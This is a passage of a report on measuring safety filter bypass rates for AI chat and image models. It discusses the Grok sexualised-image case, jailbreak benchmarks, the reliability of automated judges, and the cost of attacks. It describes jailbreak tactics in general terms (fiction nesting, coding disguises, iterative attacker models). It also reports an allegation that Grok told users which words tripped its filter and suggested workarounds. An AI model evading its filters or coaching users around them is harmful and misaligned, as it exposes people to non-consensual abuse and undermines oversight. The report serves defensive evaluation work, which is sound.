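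A single demonstration can still be informative when the attack is simple. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported in July that researchers at the security company Mindgard had found a short prompt that made Grok produce nude and bloody images without explicitly asking for them. The same jailbreak had already worked on ChatGPT. This shows that two competing companies had missed the same weakness, though not how often either service fails. All of these results concern still images. A video filter has more to check, because the harm may lie in a few frames or in the movement between them.

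### The Grok image-editing case

The best-known failure of an image service involves Grok, a chatbot whose developer was called xAI when the failure began and is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Grok has a public account on X, the social network Musk also controls. Just before Christmas 2025, Grok gained a button that let users edit any image on the platform, according to an AFP report carried in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Users could also ask Grok's account to alter a photo, and it would post the result publicly. A stranger could take a photo from someone's post, sexualise it and circulate it without leaving X, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026).

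Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) obtained these counts from an analytics company for their New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

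Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. The Times used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran an AI-assisted analysis of a random sample. *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's report for the research nonprofit AI Forensics, covered an earlier week, mostly before the surge.

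| Estimate | Images examined | Dates | What it counted | Share | Scaled-up total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3.0 million |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | None given |

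The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions. CCDH's included underwear and swimwear, and according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the group cautioned that it hadn't looked at the original photos or the prompts, or determined consent. Its total therefore includes some pictures that people wanted of themselves. But the Times counted more narrowly, used a much larger sample, and still reached 1.8 million, so the scale isn't in serious doubt.

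The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and any mistakes in judging age would add to the uncertainty. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats CCDH's estimate as a minimum and assumes that every sexualised image falls within the legal category of child sexual abuse. Bouchaud's figure of 2% isn't comparable, because it covers every picture of someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, sexual or not.

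On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to users who paid for premium features, and the number of images fell significantly. About a week later X said it would no longer let anyone prompt the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. Musk said on 14 January that, with the adult setting on, Grok should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones.

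Nine journalists soon tested the result for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) by asking Grok to alter photos of clothed people. According to tech360.tv, the photos showed the reporters and others, and the requests were for sexually provocative or humiliating poses. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts, including 31 in which the reporters had told it that the subject was vulnerable. In a second round it complied with 29 of 43, even when told that the subjects hadn't consented. With samples this small, the drop from 82% to 67% could be chance. The security company Malwarebytes notes in its summary that systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the identical prompts, so the industry was clearly able to refuse them.

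Virginia's investigators allege that in November Grok still sexualised ordinary photos of real people without asking about consent, according to Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*. They also allege that when Grok blocked a request, it listed the words that had triggered the filter and suggested alternatives, which would mean the chat model was helping users get around the image filter.

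### What regulators have done

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, was the first of the regulators with a formal case to act. It contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation on 12 January. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* records that Ofcom also announced its own tests of X and Grok for February and March. In the October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content after X fixed separate faults in how it kept pornography from children. Nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom hadn't yet issued the provisional notice that comes before a final decision.

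The UK investigation has much the same gap as X's restrictions. The law firm Katten explains that British law treats AI images shared on a social network like any other user post, but exempts some chatbots whose users can interact only with the chatbot. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that the law limits what the regulator can do about standalone chatbots that make sexual deepfakes.

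The European Commission ordered X to keep all its documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to manage systemic risks, was still open in December, when an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January. South Korea, Canada and Brazil opened formal investigations, CyberScoop reported.

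In the United States, the states have taken most of the action. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter and gave it five days to describe its remedies, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. A joint letter from attorneys general, published in *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* by the D.C. Attorney General's office, asked xAI to let every X user control whether Grok could edit their content, which would give the service information about consent that no classifier can get from pixels.

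On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued under their consumer protection laws, arguing that the companies had misled people about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful. The courts haven't ruled on either case. The Justice Department took the opposing position in August, arguing that only users were to blame, according to The New Republic's *Two States Sue Elon Musk’s AI Company Over Deepfake Porn*.

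### A bypassed filter or a missing restriction

The dispute over blame is partly about whether users got around a safeguard or there was none. X's safety team said in November that people had deliberately got around the protections. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that xAI had already sued one user. Virginia contends in its complaint that the companies declined to install protections that most major developers use. The complaint cites published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent", according to the AP report in HeadTopics' *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*.

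The public evidence on January's images mostly supports the states' account. Users asked in plain words and Grok complied in public, hundreds of thousands of times a day. X's later statement that it would "no longer" allow such requests implies that it had allowed them. Some users may well have disguised their requests too, but they didn't need to. The Reuters prompts also described the abuse openly, so they tested how much X's new restriction covered and are little evidence of how hard it would be for an attacker to get around. Mindgard's prompt is a much clearer example of a bypass because it didn't mention the intended result.

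By 2022, Stable Diffusion's filter had missed some sexual images and failed to block violence. A better classifier could have caught more of the sexual images, but it would not have stopped the violence, which wasn't on the filter's list. A residual bypass rate measures how well a provider enforces its own rules, so a service with few rules can report a very low rate while producing millions of abusive pictures. Outside testers need a fixed list of harms that is independent of the provider's policy.

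### How the risk differs from chat

Reviewing conversations afterwards is less useful for images than for weapons research. A sexual image of a real person can injure her as soon as someone sees it, while a dangerous answer from a chat model usually does no damage until someone acts on it, which may take months of skilled work. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still up on 15 January, and that images from deleted posts remained available at their direct addresses.

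Uplift is also a poor guide here. Tools for undressing people in photos existed long before Grok gained its image editor, so in a narrow sense the editor gave abusers little they couldn't already get. But it made the abuse easier and gave it an audience. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked images of real people, which hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023.

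Volume therefore matters more than the skill of the best attacker. A jailbreak that takes an expert 30 hours to find is serious for a biology filter, but it would hardly have changed the total on X, whereas a small failure rate on plain requests would have. If X had blocked 99% of the requests behind the Times's 1.8 million images, and users had kept asking at the same rate, Grok would still have posted 18,000 in nine days, about 2,000 a day. In practice many users would have given up after a few refusals, and the fall in output after the paywall suggests that even modest obstacles put people off. Limits on how many images an account can request do little against a patient expert, but they could prevent much of this kind of abuse.

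## Measuring how often a filter is bypassed

To measure a bypass rate, a tester picks a set of prohibited requests, sends them to the system, decides which answers count as bypasses and divides by the number of attempts. The choices made at each step can change the result several times over. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare the problem to a clinical trial, which can't show that a new drug is better by comparing two-year survival on it with three-year survival on the old one. Comparisons of attack success rates often have the same flaw, for example when one study tries each request once and another tries it many times and keeps the best result.

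Chouldechova and colleagues treat an observed rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability is well defined only if the tester specifies what counts as success, which population of requests the test set represents, and what the attacker knows and can do.

### Choosing prohibited requests and harmless twins

A test set needs harmless requests as well as prohibited ones. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 hostile prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, each paired with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. One hostile prompt asks for a laboratory protocol for a nerve agent, and its harmless counterpart asks for a protocol for aspirin. In another pair, the harmless prompt asks for an account of a 1950 robbery in Boston, while the hostile one asks for the robbery to be restaged today, with details of how the robbers disable a modern security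 system.

A filter that flags almost everything will have a low bypass rate, so tests should also include harmless prompts. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six filters on well-known jailbreaks and on 417 plainly worded harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless twin. Meta's PromptGuard let through almost none of the jailbreaks in most of the tests, so it would rank near the top by bypass rate alone, but it also flagged essentially all of the harmless prompts. LlamaGuard, another Meta filter, caught 96% of the plain harmful prompts and flagged 6% of the harmless ones.

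Models show the same trade-off. Of the 26 that Knight and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, at 14.09 out of 100, but it refused 21.8% of the harmless twins. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 1.4% of them and had a risk score of 66.29. (The paper gives two refusal rates for DeepSeek-R1, 0.06% in the abstract and 0.60% in the results. Only the higher figure is possible, because a single refusal in 500 prompts is already 0.2%.)

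Someone also has to decide which twins are harmless. Xin and colleagues' harmless set includes a request to describe how two school shooters planned their attack. Their test counts flagging this request as a mistake, although some providers would want it flagged.

The way testers collect hostile prompts can bias comparisons between models. If testers keep a prompt because it worked against one company's model, that model will look weaker than rivals they never tried it on. To limit this, Knight and colleagues developed about a fifth of their prompts against each of four companies' models and the remaining fifth against models from other developers.

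The measured bypass rate also depends on which jailbreaks are tested. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a draft benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The team sent 1,200 prompts in 12 hazard categories to 39 open-weight models, first in plain form and then rewritten with a range of jailbreak tactics. The average share of acceptable answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. That average weighted every tactic equally, although two had a large effect and one had almost none. In a smaller test with images, one tactic worked every time against one model and never against another.

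An average success rate across tactics can understate what a well-informed attacker would achieve. If two of ten tactics work half the time and the other eight work 5% of the time, the average is 14%, but an attacker who knows which tactics to use gets 50%. AI4I's *Jailbreaks and frontier models* (2026) gives a more useful figure for this purpose, the success rate of the most effective attack. The researchers tested 7,826 harmful aims, and their best attack succeeded 11.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. They found that the models were most vulnerable to attacks that adapted to their answers, which a fixed list of prompts can't reproduce.

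### Testing the deployed system

Many published jailbreak rates come from tests of models without the filters that surround them in a product. Xin and colleagues measured how much difference the filters make. One attack they tested, TAP, uses a language model to repeatedly revise prompts to attack another model. It got harmful answers from Mistral-7B, a small open model, 98% of the time. When the researchers added a filter, the share of attempts that passed undetected ranged from 1% with OpenAI's o3 model as the filter to 55% with InjecGuard, which is designed to avoid false alarms.

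As in the image studies, these pass rates include attempts where the model refused or gave a useless answer, so they are not bypass rates. If the unfiltered model gives harmful answers to a share *a* of attempts, and the filter passes a share *b*, the bypass rate lies between *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *a* and *b*. The width of this range varies greatly, as three of the study's results with OpenAI's moderation filter show.

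| Model and attack | Harmful answers without a filter | Attempts the filter passed | Possible bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TAP | 98% | 28% | 26–28% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, request disguised as a coding task | 54% | 47% | 1–47% |
| GPT-4o, request nested inside fiction | 5% | 26% | 0–5% |

In the GPT-4 Turbo case, the filter might have caught nearly all of the harmful answers or almost none. A tester can find out only by recording whether each attempt produced a harmful answer and whether the filter caught it, then counting the harmful answers it missed.

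Most of the attacks in the study were designed to beat a model and didn't account for a filter, so the results probably overstate how well the filters would stop an attacker who knew about them. Xin and colleagues found that attacks with more natural-looking prompts got past some filters more often.

Anthropic made a similar comparison in 2025, using synthetic prompts on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts included many of the most effective attacks known at the time and some designed to get around classifiers. Adding classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Testing the model alone would have overstated the bypass rate about twentyfold.

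Testers should also reach the model the same way customers do. While developing their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs can act as jailbreaks, so even a perfect classifier can fail if the software around it is misconfigured. Testing the classifier alone wouldn't reveal such a bug. If the provider exempts test accounts from its usual suspensions, the tester should report that, because a real attacker might lose access partway through.

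### Defining success

The loosest definition of success counts any answer that isn't a refusal. This inflates the rate, because a model can appear to comply without providing anything useful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) cites earlier work showing that many jailbreaks with high reported success rates are "empty" in this sense.

A stricter method is to score each answer against a rubric. For each hostile prompt in FORTRESS, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer gives specific quantities or names the necessary equipment. The questions are meant to identify help that goes beyond what other sources easily provide. Three language models answer each question by majority vote, and the prompt's score is the share of questions answered yes. The model's risk score is the average across prompts.

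This score measures the average share of the listed details that a model gives away, which is different from an attack success rate. A model that gives away 30% of the details on every prompt scores 30, and so does a model that answers 30% of prompts completely and refuses the rest. If a response counted as a bypass only when it contained at least half the details, the first model would have an attack success rate of 0% and the second would have a rate of 30%.

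Anthropic's red-team programme grades answers by comparing them with those of an unguarded model:

1. The researchers put each target question to a model without safeguards.
2. A language model turns the unguarded answers into a rubric of key pieces of information.
3. Further model calls check how many of the rubric's criteria the guarded system's answer meets.
4. The answer counts as harmful if it scores at least half as much as the unguarded model did.

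Over four red-teaming campaigns, Cunningham and colleagues recorded 21 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that met this standard on more than five of the eight questions. Only five attacks met it on all eight, so counting only those would reduce the number of reported failures to about a quarter.

Comparing answers with an unguarded model's avoids having to decide in advance how much detail is dangerous. But an answer that meets half the criteria may not give half the practical help, since one missing step can make a protocol useless, while some missing details might be in any textbook. The threshold also rises as models improve. An answer that counted as a bypass one year could fall below the threshold the next because the newer unguarded model writes more, even though the answer would be just as useful to an attacker.

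The measured success rate also depends on how a study counts answers that a classifier stops partway through. When they tested classifiers on stored attacks, Cunningham and colleagues graded the model's full answer for harm but counted the attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point. This may understate the success rate, as they acknowledge, because the user of a live service could have read some of the text before the classifier intervened.

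### Lost answer quality

A jailbreak that gets an answer past a filter can also make that answer worse, because decoding the request and disguising the answer can interfere with the model's work on the task itself. To measure the loss, Cunningham and colleagues used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, to test two attacks that scatter the request and disguise the answer. The questions are harmless, so the researchers could check the answers without producing anything dangerous.

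Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% of the questions right when asked normally. Its score fell to 32.3% under one of the techniques and 49% under the other. Guessing would give 25%, since each question has four options. The model therefore kept about 15% of its margin over guessing under the first technique and about half under the second.

Two jailbreaks with the same number of bypasses could therefore help an attacker to very different degrees. A tester who counts only bypasses might overrate a clumsy disguise that often gets past the filter but leaves the model barely able to do chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues are only partly reassured by this loss of quality, because the gap between the two techniques suggests that attackers can find others that do less damage. A provider that relies on the loss as a protection should measure it again for each new jailbreak. Multiple-choice questions are also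 only a proxy for the long, practical answers an attacker would want, where one early error can ruin the rest.

### Grading thousands of answers

Few testers can afford to have people read every answer, so most use an automated judge. This can be a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers or a general language model with grading instructions. Gao checked four judges against human labels on 596 answers. In the table, precision is the share of the judge's flagged answers that people also called harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flagged. Gao's figures imply that people considered about 45% of the answers harmful. The last column gives the attack success rate each judge would have reported.

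| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, trained for the task | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

So the same answers would give a success rate from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. The three general models were small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so this range is close to a worst case. With much larger models and a specific rubric for each prompt, FORTRESS's panel of judges reached 92% precision and 94% recall.

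Testers can correct for a judge's known errors. Let *r* be the share of answers that the judge reports as harmful, *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, and *m* the share of harmful answers that it misses. If the true rate is *p*, then

*r* = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*, which gives *p* = (*r* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

The judge used for AILuminate Security wrongly flagged 29.7% of harmless answers and missed 17.1% of harmful ones. It rated 39.9% of the answers to jailbreak prompts as harmful, and correcting for these errors reduces that to about 19%. Goel and colleagues considered four other judges. If the true rate were 20%, the five judges would have given rates of 4%, 23%, 27%, 40% and 78%.

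The correction gives a negative number for the plain prompts, because the judge flagged only 20.1% of those answers, which is less than its supposed rate of false alarms. The likely reason is that the team measured the judge's errors on prompts rewritten as jailbreaks, and the judge makes fewer mistakes on plain ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes how, more generally, judges become less reliable when the attack, the model or the type of request changes, so a new attack may appear more successful only because the judge makes more errors on it.

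MLCommons acknowledges that its benchmark's judge isn't yet accurate enough for high-stakes decisions. The benchmark grades each model relative to a reference model scored by the same judge, which cancels some of the error. MLCommons planned a full version for early 2026 but still listed the benchmark as a draft in June.

A judge's false alarms distort the measured bypass rate most when few attacks succeed. Gao's figures imply that the HarmBench classifier wrongly flags about 16% of harmless answers, so if only 1% of attacks succeeded, the measured rate would be about 17%. Gao recommends multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. Using the precision of 0.835 from the original test would still give 14%, because precision falls when successful attacks are rarer and would be only about 6% here. A judge would probably make fewer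 mistakes on plain refusals than on the answers in Gao's test, but it is safer to have people check every apparent bypass and a random sample of the rest.

A refusal at the start of a harmful answer can also mislead judges. Gao took answers that the judges had correctly called harmful and put a one-sentence refusal in front, without changing the harmful text. The general models reversed between 39% and 88% of their verdicts. The trained classifier reversed only 0.4%, but an attack that used the classifier's own internal workings changed its verdict on 21 of 30 answers. Models often apologise before complying, so this weakness could lower a measured bypass rate even when nobody is trying to cheat.

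The judge may also refuse to grade an answer. In Anthropic's public demonstration, the automated judge refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for one question. Correcting the judge's faults would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions. But a judge is most likely to refuse the most harmful answers, so a tester who excludes refusals or counts them as failed attacks will tend to understate the bypass rate.

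### Computing the rate and its interval

If *k* of *n* independent attempts bypass the filter, the estimated bypass rate is *p* = *k*/*n*, with a standard error of about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For Anthropic's 4.4% bypass rate on 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.2 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from about 4.0% to 4.8%. A test with 500 prompts is much less precise. Five bypasses would give a rate of 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%.

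These intervals assume that every prompt is an independent test, but synthetic prompts often come in families that share a technique. If 10,000 prompts came from 100 families of 100, and results within a family had a correlation of 0.1, the test would provide about as much information as 917 independent prompts. The interval around 4.4% would widen to about 3.1% to 5.7%. Testers can account for this correlation by resampling whole families instead of individual prompts. Even the wider interval doesn't account for errors by the judge or a poor choice of requests.

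Human red-teaming produces very few finds from a very large number of queries, and such counts are usually modeled with a Poisson distribution. The lower limit of an exact 95% interval for a count of *k* is the expected count that would produce *k* or more finds 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the expected count that would produce *k* or fewer finds 2.5% of the time. The interval is 6.92 to 22.23 for 13 finds and 0.24 to 7.22 for two. Dividing both limits by the number of queries gives an interval for the rate of finds per query, which can be calculated for the red-team results that Cunningham and colleagues reported for their four filter designs.

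| Filter | High-risk finds | Queries | Finds per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011–0.0320 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 |
| Final design, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 |

The exchange classifier's rate is about half the older pair's, but almost all of the older pair's interval lies within the exchange classifier's. Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it helps to compare them directly. The exact 95% interval for the ratio of the exchange classifier's rate to the older pair's runs from about one twentieth to about two, so the exchange classifier could be far more robust than the older pair or only half as robust. If the true rates were equal, a result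 at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

The result is somewhat clearer when the three newer designs are combined. They had eight finds in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older two. A difference this large in their favour would happen by chance less than 5% of the time. But the designs guarded different versions of Claude, and the researchers changed the bounty programme before testing the last two. They replaced four of the eight questions, showed red-teamers sample rubrics and changed the rewards. These changes were meant to make red-teaming more effective, so they may have made the newer designs look worse than they are.

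Even these intervals are too narrow, because red-team queries aren't independent trials. One person may send thousands of queries while refining a single idea, learning from earlier failures, and can often adapt one successful jailbreak into another. A few talented participants may also account for most of the jailbreaks found, so one of them joining or leaving could change the rate more than a new filter would. Comparing the number of jailbreaks found per participant, or resampling participants, would give a more realistic interval.

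The rate also depends on which queries are counted. Cunningham and colleagues counted a user's queries only if the classifier had refused more than 5% of them, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. This is reasonable, but it could also exclude a skilled red-teamer whose prompts rarely triggered the classifier.

Thirteen working attacks found in 695,000 queries is one per 53,000 or so. This figure measures how hard it was to discover an attack, not the residual bypass rate, because an attack that has been discovered may work on most requests until the provider fixes it. The hours and money needed to discover an attack are a better measure of how much protection that difficulty provides.

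### Repeated attempts

To work out what a persistent attacker can achieve, suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and so fails with probability 1 − *p*. When attempts are independent, *n* of them all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a *p* of 1% and 100 tries, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

This calculation assumes that every request is equally likely to get through. Suppose half the requests succeed on 2% of tries and the other half never succeed. The average is still 1%, but after 100 tries at each request, the attacker has succeeded on 87% of the vulnerable half, or 43% of all requests. More tries cannot raise this above 50%. For a given average, differences between requests always lower the success rate after repeated tries, because more of the successes are repeats on requests that have already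 got through.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this variation to forecast success rates. They assume that the single-try probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*, and an average of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Under this model, the share of requests still blocked after *n* tries falls roughly in proportion to *n*⁻ᵃ once *n* is large. A small *a* means that many requests have almost no chance of getting through on any one try, so this share falls slowly. The table compares three distributions with the same average.

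| Single-try success probabilities | 1 try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2% for half, zero for half | 1% | 43% | 50% |
| Beta distribution with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 9.9 | 1% | 22% | 37% |

To tell these cases apart, a provider has to try each request several times and record the results for each one separately, because the 1% average combines them. Using 100 samples, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that some models that seemed robust with few tries rapidly became vulnerable with more.

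System settings can change how jailbreak success rates vary across prompts without changing the average. In an experiment with 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues varied the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. Except at the highest temperatures, the average single-try success rate barely changed, but the probabilities for individual prompts changed a great deal. Two versions of a model could therefore pass the same single-try test and still differ widely in how often they are jailbroken when an attacker repeats requests.

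Forecasts are least reliable for rare filter failures, which are often the ones a provider most wants to predict. If the filter blocks a request 100 times in a row, the request's success probability could still be as high as 3%, and at that rate an attacker would almost certainly get through within 1,000 tries. The forecast's accuracy for such a request depends heavily on whether the Beta distribution has the right shape near zero, where the test provides little information.

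Real attackers also learn from the answers and change their prompts, which raises *p* over time. The provider can counter this, because repeated failures make an account conspicuous. Anthropic notes that outside its public demonstration, it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers and update the filter if it found a weakness. A forecast for 1,000 tries therefore describes a real threat only if an attacker can make that many without losing access, perhaps by spreading them across accounts.

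### When a test finds no bypass

A filter can have a positive bypass rate even if a test finds no bypasses. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest rate that would still produce no bypasses in 5% of tests. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Zero bypasses in 1,000 attempts gives an upper limit of 0.3%, and a tester would need three million attempts without a bypass to rule out a rate above one in a million.

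For the two classifiers in sequence, Anthropic's bounty programme produced 569,000 queries and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions in enough detail, which gives an upper limit of 0.0053 such jailbreaks per thousand queries. This limit applies only to attempts like those in the programme, made by similar people using similar methods, so it is consistent with the universal jailbreaks that outside experts found for the same system.

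Participants are often a better unit than queries. In an earlier programme, Anthropic asked outsiders to find one jailbreak that would get answers to ten prohibited questions. None of the 183 active participants succeeded, so the rule gives an upper limit of about 1.6% on the success rate among similar people. In the later public demonstration, the 339 people who had got past at least one question produced one universal jailbreak, a rate of about 0.3%. The later test used an updated system and eight questions, so the two aren't exactly comparable, but 0.3% is well below the earlier limit. For the final design in the table, no attack got answers to all eight questions in 198,000 queries, which gives a limit of 0.015 per thousand queries. That limit also assumes the queries are independent, and counting participants instead would give a much higher one.

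### What live traffic can show

Live traffic covers the requests that matter most, but it doesn't reveal the bypass rate directly. The provider has a record of what the filter flagged, and a missed bypass looks like any other conversation. Using the miss rate M and the false-refusal rate F from earlier, if a share *h* of *N* requests is hostile, the number of flags is

*N* × *h* × (1 − M) + *N* × (1 − *h*) × F.

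A provider can estimate how many requests its filter flagged correctly by reviewing a sample of the flagged ones. But that number depends on both the share of requests that are hostile and the filter's miss rate, and the provider knows neither.

In the earlier worked example of a provider with 1 billion requests a month, the filter blocked 95,000 of 100,000 hostile requests. If there were 200,000 hostile requests and the filter missed 52.5% of them, it would still block 95,000, and the number of false refusals would be practically the same. The provider's records would look identical, but 105,000 hostile requests would have got through instead of 5,000. Likewise, the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on live traffic can't be used to work out how often the filter should have intervened.

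Measuring bypasses requires reviewing conversations that the filter passed. Simple random sampling is inefficient because, at five bypasses per million requests, a reviewer would have to read about 200,000 conversations to expect to find one. If the provider sampled 100,000 and found none, the 95% upper confidence bound would still be about 30 per million by the rule of three, or 30,000 bypasses a month at a billion monthly requests.

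It is better to sample more heavily from conversations that scored just below the blocking threshold. Suppose the highest-scoring 1% of passed conversations contain 4,000 of the 5,000 bypasses. A sample of 50,000 from this group would contain about 20 on average, enough for a rough estimate. A sample of the same size from the other 99% would probably contain none, and the upper limit from the rule of three would be about 59,000 bypasses there. The uncertainty comes mainly from attacks that the filter scores as completely harmless, which the best attackers try to create. The provider can reduce it by sampling on grounds other than the filter's score. For example, it can sample other conversations from accounts that have triggered the filter repeatedly, because someone who is blocked 30 times and then stops being blocked may have either given up or found a way through.

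The provider can also plant its own hostile requests in the live service's traffic at random times and count how many get past the filter. This gives a true miss rate for those requests and quickly reveals a broken or misconfigured filter, but it doesn't show how the filter performs against attacks the provider hasn't thought of.

By reviewing stored conversations, the provider can find jailbreaks that the filter missed. When someone reports a new jailbreak, the provider can search these conversations for earlier uses of it and estimate how long it had gone unnoticed. If a model does the reviewing, it may miss the same jailbreaks as the filter, so human reviewers should check a sample of the conversations that both passed.

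Abuse reports come from outside the system and can reveal failures that no classifier recognised. The number of reports depends on the harm. A woman may complain within hours if someone sexualises her photo, but if a chat model explains part of a weapon, there may be nobody to report it. Reports therefore give only a minimum number of bypasses, and they could fall because fewer people complain, even if bypasses are just as common.

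The overlap between two independent methods of finding bypasses can indicate how many both have missed. For example, if delayed review finds 400 bypasses, abuse reports identify 50, and 20 appear in both, then review has caught 40% of the reported cases. If it caught the same share of all bypasses, the total would be about 1,000, of which 570 remain undiscovered. In practice, both methods tend to catch the most blatant cases, which inflates the overlap, so the true total is probably higher.

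## Measuring what a bypass costs the attacker

A bypass rate is a poor measure of whether a filter would stop a determined attacker, who can keep trying. If each attempt costs 10 cents and 1% succeed, a bypass costs $10 on average, which would deter almost nobody planning a serious attack. The same 1% rate would be much better protection if each attempt took an hour of a specialist's time.

Reuse lowers the cost further. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak pays for the search once and can use the result until the provider fixes it. Suppose the search costs *D*, the attacker gets *N* bypasses before the fix, and each attempt with the finished jailbreak costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q*. The average cost per bypass is then

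*D*/*N* + *c*/*q*.

Suppose finding a jailbreak costs $2,000, each attempt to use it costs 10 cents, and 80% of attempts succeed. The first bypass then costs about $2,000, but the average over 1,000 bypasses is $2.13. Someone who copies the jailbreak from a public forum pays about 13 cents per bypass. Researchers who report a cost therefore need to specify whether it covers finding a jailbreak or using one.

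### Spending per success

The simplest measure of cost is the average spending per attempt divided by the attack success rate. If an attempt costs 20 cents and 4% of attempts succeed, a bypass costs $5 on average. If 80% of attempts succeed on the same model without safeguards, each success costs 25 cents, so the safeguards multiply the attacker's cost by 20. This ratio has no units, so testers can calculate it from money, hours or message counts.

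*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio of attempts to successes to evaluate a defence that makes a model reason about where a conversation is heading before each answer. In one test on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, an automated attacker had up to ten attempts at each harmful request. Without the defence, the attacker averaged 3.5 attempts per request and succeeded on 90.8% of requests, or about 3.9 attempts per success. With the defence, it averaged 8.0 attempts and succeeded on 38.3%, or about 21 attempts per success. The success rate fell by a factor of 2.4, but attempts per success rose by a factor of 5.4 because the attacker also made more attempts at each request.

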